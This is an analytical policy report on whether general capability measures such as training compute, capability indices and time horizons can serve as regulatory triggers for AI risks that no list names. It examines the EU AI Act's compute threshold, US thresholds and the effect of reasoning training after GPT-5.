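# General capability measures as triggers for AI risks that no list names

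## Why a list of dangers might need a general capability trigger

A general capability trigger is a rule that imposes duties on an AI developer once a model reaches a set level of overall ability, even if no one has shown that the model poses a specific danger. Most AI laws and company safety policies instead list dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and developers test their models for those. Some also include a general trigger in case the list leaves something out. Whether this helps depends on how closely overall ability corresponds to danger, and on what people do once a model reaches the trigger.

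In this report, a domain list is a fixed set of named dangers that developers must test for under a law or policy. A general capability proxy is a measure of a model's overall capability that regulators or companies use as a stand-in for risk. A trigger is a preset value of a measure at which duties such as testing, reporting or stronger safeguards begin to apply. A catch-all is a trigger meant to cover dangers that the domain list does not name.

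### What the lists contain

AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve policies that existed by the end of 2025. The counts below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Danger | Policies listing it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons (often with radiological and nuclear ones) | 11 of 12 | All but Cohere |
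| Hacking | 11 of 12 | All but Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 of 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 of 12 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 of 12 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 of 12 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

Not every entry in the table has a threshold. Anthropic, for instance, listed hacking only as something to investigate. The legal lists that METR compares with the policies are about as short. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage, but only if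 the model has done one of a few named things, such as giving expert help with a weapon.

Companies also revise their lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Sixteen months later, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it judged that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second tier of five "Research Categories", which it studies but tracks less closely. OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal obligations. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported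 that OpenAI was revising the main framework again.

Anthropic's list has changed too. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, none specifically for hacking. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that hold sensitive positions and could commit sabotage, and automated research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

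Companies have made only weak written commitments to look for dangers that their lists omit. In 2023 OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version provides for a review of the categories periodically or when significant new information turns up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. The scores cover only written commitments, and for Anthropic they cover a version that the company has since replaced, so actual practice may be better, though the documents don't require it to be.

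### Four measures of overall capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training starts, which is one reason the European Union chose it for the threshold in its AI Act.

A capability index is a single number computed from a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Nobody can calculate it until there is a model to test, but unlike raw compute, it reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs.

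A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

AI research automation is the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing AI systems. Unlike the other three, it describes what happens inside a company, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company to report it.

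Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, rises as methods improve. Comparing models from different years therefore requires a measure called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for those gains. In Anthropic's example, if a developer uses three times the compute with methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9.

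General capability measures already appear among the named dangers, though they fit a little awkwardly. Under Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, a model's autonomy counts as "High" if the model can complete a range of general tasks equivalent to "multiple days' worth" of human labour. This threshold is close to a time horizon, and it does not specify what the tasks are for.

### The argument for a catch-all

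Tests for dangerous capabilities cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for. Questions about whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, don't test for a danger nobody thought of. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide "pause button" to stop training runs above a compute limit. They note that aviation engineers can work out risk from historical data and known kinds of failure, whereas advanced AI systems are new, opaque and changing in many fields at once, and tests for dangerous capabilities "fail to address unknown failure modes".

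The history of Anthropic's policy supports the claim that the people who write a policy cannot reliably list the risks of abilities that models do not yet have. In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out many-step tasks on their own, and new risks had come with each new ability. The company described the policy as its attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written". Companies worked hard to build browsing and computer use, so this history does not show that general models gain abilities nobody aimed for. People tend to state that stronger claim more confidently than the evidence allows, but the argument for a general trigger probably does not need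 it.

If unlisted dangers tend to appear as AI systems become more capable overall, a measure of overall capability may give warning of them. Anthropic reasons partly this way about automated AI research, which it expects could make all its listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly.

Targeted tests miss unknown failures, but it doesn't follow that a compute limit catches them. Al Ramiah and colleagues largely acknowledge this. They call compute an indirect proxy for risk, and they favour it because regulators can measure it objectively and act on it before a dangerous model exists. They also concede that better methods will soon make any fixed limit out of date. They suggest running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best model needed. In effect, they want to track general capability, and they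 use compute because the figure is available early.

### The objection that nobody can test for an unnamed danger

The opposing view is easy to state. If nobody can say what a danger is, nobody can test for it, and nobody can build a defence against it. OpenAI starts from the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

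- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm would mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of, say, 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

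An unnamed danger fails the first two by definition. Cohere has applied a similar standard to named dangers. Stelling and colleagues report that the company left out self-replication and nuclear risks because it considered the research on them immature and often unclear about how the harm would occur.

The objection is strongest for safeguards. To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content of concern. Nobody can build such a classifier without knowing what content it should block. A company that holds back a useful model because the model is generally capable also gives up definite benefits to avoid a harm that no one has described.

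Some protections, however, do not depend on identifying a specific danger. Securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft limits every kind of misuse that would begin with stealing them. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include some form of weight security. Logging what a model does, or releasing it to a small group first, can also help against dangers that no one has identified.

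Naming a danger also does not make it measurable. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it does not think those tests alone make a strong case that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If lists could include only measurable dangers, some of the dangers at the top of every list would have trouble qualifying.

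The objection is partly right, because a general trigger can prompt broad defences and a search for dangers missing from the list, but not a targeted defence.

### Three conditions

A catch-all is useful against an unlisted danger if three things hold:

1. The hazard rises with general capability.
2. The trigger fires before the harm.
3. What follows the trigger can find or limit a hazard that nobody has named.

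A model's general capability is a poor guide to its hazards when it has an uneven capability profile, meaning it is far stronger in some fields than its overall level suggests and far weaker in others. A model with a modest overall score can still have one dangerous skill. OpenAI noted in 2023 that abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so it tied its commitments to a rise in any single category.

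A developer can know a model's training compute before training starts, but can measure its index score or time horizon only when the model is finished or nearly finished. Research automation can take even longer to establish. One of OpenAI's two definitions of fully automated AI research requires the company to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Safeguards take time to prepare, so a warning a week before the harm may help very little.

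The last condition gets the least attention. If crossing the general capability threshold only obliges a developer to run the tests for the listed domains, then more models get tested for the same dangers, and unlisted dangers are no more likely to be found. To address those, the duties have to include open-ended investigation, or protections that work whatever the danger is.

### Filters, safeguards and two kinds of error

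A threshold on a general measure can be used as a filter, to select which models people examine, or as a trigger, to determine which models must have stronger safeguards before development or release goes ahead. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would use compute only as an initial filter, because it is easy to measure and forecast but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, could then be used to determine when extra safeguards are necessary.

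In principle they would prefer to limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do. US guidance holds that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are currently too unreliable for such limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also describes compute as "at best" an initial filter. A capability index or a time horizon falls between compute and risk. It reflects what a model can do more closely than compute does, but it does not identify a particular harm.

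The consequences of a mistake depend on the trigger's job. A trigger can miss a hazardous model or catch a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The Forum warns that a compute threshold may miss smaller models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with larger, benign ones. A false alarm from a filter leads to some testing that finds nothing, whereas one from a trigger for safeguards may delay or restrict a useful product. This is a reason to set a filter low and accept more false alarms.

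An invented example shows how to count the errors. Suppose 20 of 200 models lie above the line. Ten of the 200 are hazardous, and seven of those ten lie above it. The line catches 70% of the hazardous models (7 ÷ 10), and 35% of the models it flags are hazardous (7 ÷ 20). Picking 20 models at random would catch one hazardous model on average, so the line catches seven times as many as random picking would.

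Suppose there are another 200 models some years later, and the line is in the same place. Large training runs have become common, so 40 models are above it. Methods have also improved, so smaller models can do hazardous things, and only four of the ten hazardous models are above the line.

| Invented figures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the line | 20 | 40 |
| Hazardous models above the line | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
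| Misses | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 13 | 36 |
| Share of hazardous models that the line catches | 70% | 40% |
| Share of flagged models that are hazardous | 35% | 10% |

A random pick of 40 would catch two hazardous models on average, so the line now does only twice as well as chance. Moving it would not solve the problem, because a higher line would reduce the 36 false alarms but not the six misses, and a lower line would reduce the misses but not the false alarms. Whether the later figures are tolerable depends on how the line is used. If it selects models for further testing, testing ten to find one hazardous model may be acceptable. If it decides which models to hold back, holding back nine harmless models for every hazardous one would be much harder to defend.

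Nobody knows how many real models are hazardous, especially when the hazard has not yet been named. People can only estimate the number from harms that have already happened, and a model that has caused no known harm may still have a dangerous ability that no one has found.

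## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest duties for AI models to any model whose general capabilities roughly match those of the best existing models. Training compute is a quick way to guess which models are capable enough.

### How the Act defines the trigger

Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their products. The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that depends on two definitions.

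"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3 of the Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that depend on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

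Neither definition names a particular danger. A harm that appears on no company's list can still be a systemic risk if it has already happened or someone could reasonably have foreseen it. A danger that nobody could have imagined probably falls outside the definition until it causes harm, unless it qualifies because of the model's reach.

The first definition is also relative, so its bar rises as the best models improve, and a model that cleared it in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026. A fixed number of operations does not rise this way, and much of the later dispute over the threshold comes from this mismatch.

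Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then contest the presumption, but according to the law blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

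The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, which the Act calls designation. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and whether the model handles text, images or other material. Benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users also count. The Commission has written in guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Under Article 52, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

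In principle, developers can correct false alarms by contesting them, and the Commission can correct misses by designating models. False alarms seem much more likely to be corrected, because developers have a strong reason to contest them, while nobody has quite the same reason to report a model that the threshold missed.

The lawmakers' reasons for using compute are in *Recital 111* of the Act. (Recitals explain a law's provisions but do not create duties.) They regarded compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time, and they accepted that a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release. They also described the threshold as initial and said the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and adjust it as methods and hardware improve. Researchers have since proposed a benchmark index to the Commission.

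The same recital sets a demanding standard for any threshold, which should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A measure can predict one of these well and another badly. A language model that took an enormous amount of compute to train is very likely to be general, but the recital contains no evidence that compute also predicts whether the model is dangerous. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes a more modest purpose for the threshold, to capture the most advanced models. It estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

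### What a developer must do above the line

Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. Developers of these models must also evaluate them and protect them against theft and attack.

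The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission said developers of the most advanced models must address the four kinds of risk specified in the Code of Practice, plus threats to fundamental rights.

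Tests for the four specified risks would not reveal any others, so any catch-all effect has to come from a second duty in the Code. Besides assessing those four, every company that signs the Code's safety chapter must list other risks that could come from its model, starting from the five broad areas in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must then analyse those risks and decide which are systemic, taking account of serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.

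The Code also requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular ability. Few other rules include a similar requirement.

It is much less clear how well the duty works. The developer both lists the extra risks and decides which deserve attention. Companies also had little to build on, given the poor scores Stelling and colleagues gave their written policies for finding new kinds of risk. Enforcement is difficult too, because a regulator can check whether a company tested its model for hacking but would struggle to prove that the company should have thought of a danger nobody else had thought of.

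So far the AI Office has mainly used its powers to get information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Those questions may help prevent similar incidents, but they came after the fact. Crossing a compute threshold had given no specific warning of the incidents.

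### Counting the operations

For most language models, anyone who knows two figures can estimate training compute with a simple rule:

**FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To make a prediction for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

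| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the line |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the line |

The second row corresponds to Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same figure and credits it to RTR, an Austrian regulator. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

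Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 4,000 chips would need roughly three months to perform 10^25 operations. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so a real run would take longer. A company that rents out computing power could make this kind of rough check without seeing the model or its data.

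There is less agreement on which operations to include. Under the recital, the total covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They point out that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, about 14%. They also note that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting every version would be burdensome.

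A larger problem under either way of counting is that improvements after pre-training can make a model as capable as one above the threshold while its compute stays below it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's capability by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Adding 14% to the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table would bring the total to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold, but a fivefold gain would make the model about as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Those shares also date from before developers began spending heavily on post-training for reasoning models.

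### The argument for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the most detailed case for compute thresholds, but only as a filter that selects models for further testing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also gave the thresholds this role.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can ask for tight security while the model is still in training, because developers can estimate compute in advance.

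Compute is also hard to game. A developer could train a model to do slightly worse on one benchmark and lose almost nothing, but a developer who cuts compute without finding better methods ends up with a weaker model. And because large training runs cost so much, most small companies and universities stay below the threshold.

Outsiders can check compute in principle, but that does not mean anyone does. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute.

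The connection between compute and risk is the weaker part of the case. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of its errors in predicting data), lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Since each link is imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The correlation between compute and risk can weaken with each link between them. If each of the three links had an illustrative correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, the overall correlation in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. A correlation of 0.51 would still be useful for choosing which models to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which ones to keep off the market.

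Heim and Koessler accept this conclusion and argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. Some precautions can start at the compute threshold, provided that a developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They compare this with US environmental rules, under which officials check whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level before they carry out a full risk assessment. They think the AI Act largely follows the same approach, since crossing the threshold triggers an obligation to investigate and the findings determine most of the safeguards.

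### The case against it

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, partly because small new models often outperform much larger old ones. She also argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Cohere's lab made the same case in a shorter primer for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

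Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. This is partly fair, because many of her objections apply mainly to rules that treat compute as enough to judge a model. But the reply deals with false alarms much better than with misses. Later evaluations can clear a harmless model that the threshold catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold triggers no evaluation, so the precision of those tests doesn't help. Heim and Koessler say that other regulation partly covers low-compute models. That may be true of specialised systems with known uses, but such regulation offers little protection against a danger that no one has named.

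The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided an example when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a 2025 statement on the AI Office's approach that described both kinds of error: large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capability with less compute.

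Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link to be gradual. They also knew that a weaker link would make it hard to tell whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since smaller training runs can then produce capable models. Evidence that models just above the threshold are fairly safe would be a reason to raise it, and so would a rush of small companies crossing it.

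The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), written by academics and policy experts at the governor's request, takes a middle position. The group considered compute the most attractive cost-related threshold, at least for now, but thought that most rules should combine it with other measures. This is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's view, and even Hooker preferred better and more flexible thresholds to none. They disagree mostly about whether compute is good enough to use alone as the first step. For a catch-all, the answer depends on the number of dangerous models that are small, which nobody has counted.

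### How many models will cross the line

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is easier to estimate. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it through the end of 2028. They started with the world's total AI compute and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

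Their forecasts count all the models released by the end of each year. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When the paper was written in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the EU's threshold. The paper's median forecast is that 22 new models will cross it in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the AI Office's workload would grow every year.

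Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, and all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023 fell inside their ranges. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had used data from those same years to build the model, which weakens the evidence. The 2024 figure is a somewhat better test. They predicted 23 models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted 24. However, Kumar and Manning had still given the model the actual size of that year's largest training run as an input.

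The forecast may also overcount or undercount the models that the AI Act will cover. Some of the models it includes will never go on sale in Europe, and some image or video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. However, the database behind the forecast omits less prominent models, and companies that modify an existing model may take on duties of their own.

They also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If regulators covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, a median of 14 to 16 models would be covered each year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This would suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones. But a model that can help someone do serious harm is no less able to do so after a competitor trains a bigger one. A moving threshold makes sense if the danger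 comes from being at the frontier, or if society adapts to older models, but much less sense if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability.

### The dispute over raising the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the AI Act, through a delegated act, which is a legal measure it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. Even so, the question of changing the threshold has been unresolved since 2025.

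Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October the European Commission (2025) announced six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on training-compute thresholds.

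In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had moved other items down its list, including the criteria for systemic risk. If that order held, officials would review the threshold before improving how they judged capability without it. By April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months.

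As of late November 2026, the threshold apparently remained at 10^25 FLOP. The Act also lets the Commission designate models because of their capabilities rather than their compute, which should catch models the threshold misses, but as far as anyone outside the Commission can tell, it had never done so. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but no such list seems to have appeared.

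Raising the threshold tenfold would ease the AI Office's workload for only roughly two years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 45 models exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025, and 47 exceed 10^26 at the end of 2027. The higher threshold would still miss a model like DeepSeek-V3, and it would exclude some models that the AI Office can now examine. It makes sense if the Commission wants to supervise a small number of leading developers. To find dangers missing from the Code's list, the Commission would do better to keep the threshold low and require less of the models that look ordinary.

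### The American thresholds

US lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, developers had to tell the government about such projects, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not use compute to decide whether a developer could release a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

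California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both also apply a revenue test, placing the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

One reason to add a revenue test is that compute becomes a worse guide to a developer's resources as chips improve. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, counting only the computing for the final run and assuming cheap rental prices. They also cited evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the same run would cost about $35 million two years later, and more small companies would cross the threshold. A revenue test spares them the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A start-up with few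 customers and several billion dollars from investors could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the heaviest duties.

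## GPT-5 and the weakening link between training compute and capability

The European and American thresholds assume that a model will usually be more capable if its developer used more compute to train it. OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5, the weaker model that came before. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its main training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

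GPT-5 was roughly a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5, which had used more training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, a method that Epoch also uses for its capabilities index. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, at a time when the best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year.

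### Why a smaller training run produced a better model

Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers fine-tuning and any other refinement after the initial run. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and extra post-training began to improve capability much more than it had before.

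Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute without losing performance. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The estimate is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

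OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than the company could spare while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, may well have grown. GPT-5 is good evidence against judging a model by the compute used in its final run, but much weaker evidence that new capabilities don't take a lot of compute.

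Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months, but not for much more than a year, because it would then take up most of the budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Whether a reversal like this defeats a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose a model would once have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and reasoning training cuts that to 2 × 10^25 with no loss of capability. The model would still be above the EU's threshold, but it would now be below the one in California and New York.

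### What the count leaves out

In a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Total training compute was a fairly good measure of capability while nearly all of it went to pre-training.

Total training compute is a worse measure of capability when some operations add far more capability than others. The essay compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it with less than 10% extra compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for further pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer during the test rather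 than from the extra training. The AI Act's compute total includes reasoning training but weights all operations equally.

The training compute total leaves out some useful computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Compute rules typically count only the student's training run.

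Leaving the teacher's compute out of a student's total can make a capable student appear to have taken little compute, but including it can push weak students over the EU's threshold. If a teacher took 10^26 operations to train and a developer used it to train 50 small students, all 50 would cross the threshold, including any that could only do simple tasks such as sorting emails.

Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The AI Act counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. Neither rule counts the compute for reward models, which grade another model's answers while it trains.

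In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's order covers inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, which is also a gap. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model tries many answers or reasons for longer. The example of o1 supports the direction of that claim, but Ansari gives no measurement for the hundredfold reduction.

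A developer who saves on training this way may lose some of the savings whenever someone uses the model. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer.

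The extra cost may not matter to someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. Scher cites research in which AI systems wrote working hacking exploits for about $24 each. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of inference, only large computing clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those clusters.

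Tools make a model more capable without any further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to outside programs and databases, which makes it much better at programming. A regulator who knew every operation in the model's training would therefore still not know what the finished product could do.

Epoch AI says that if only pre-training methods were improving, regulators could simply update the threshold from time to time. Choosing a new number is much harder when several methods turn compute into capability at different rates and affect one another.

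### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Even the simpler problem of improving methods has no agreed answer. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first cost C operations costs this much after t years:

**C ÷ r^t**

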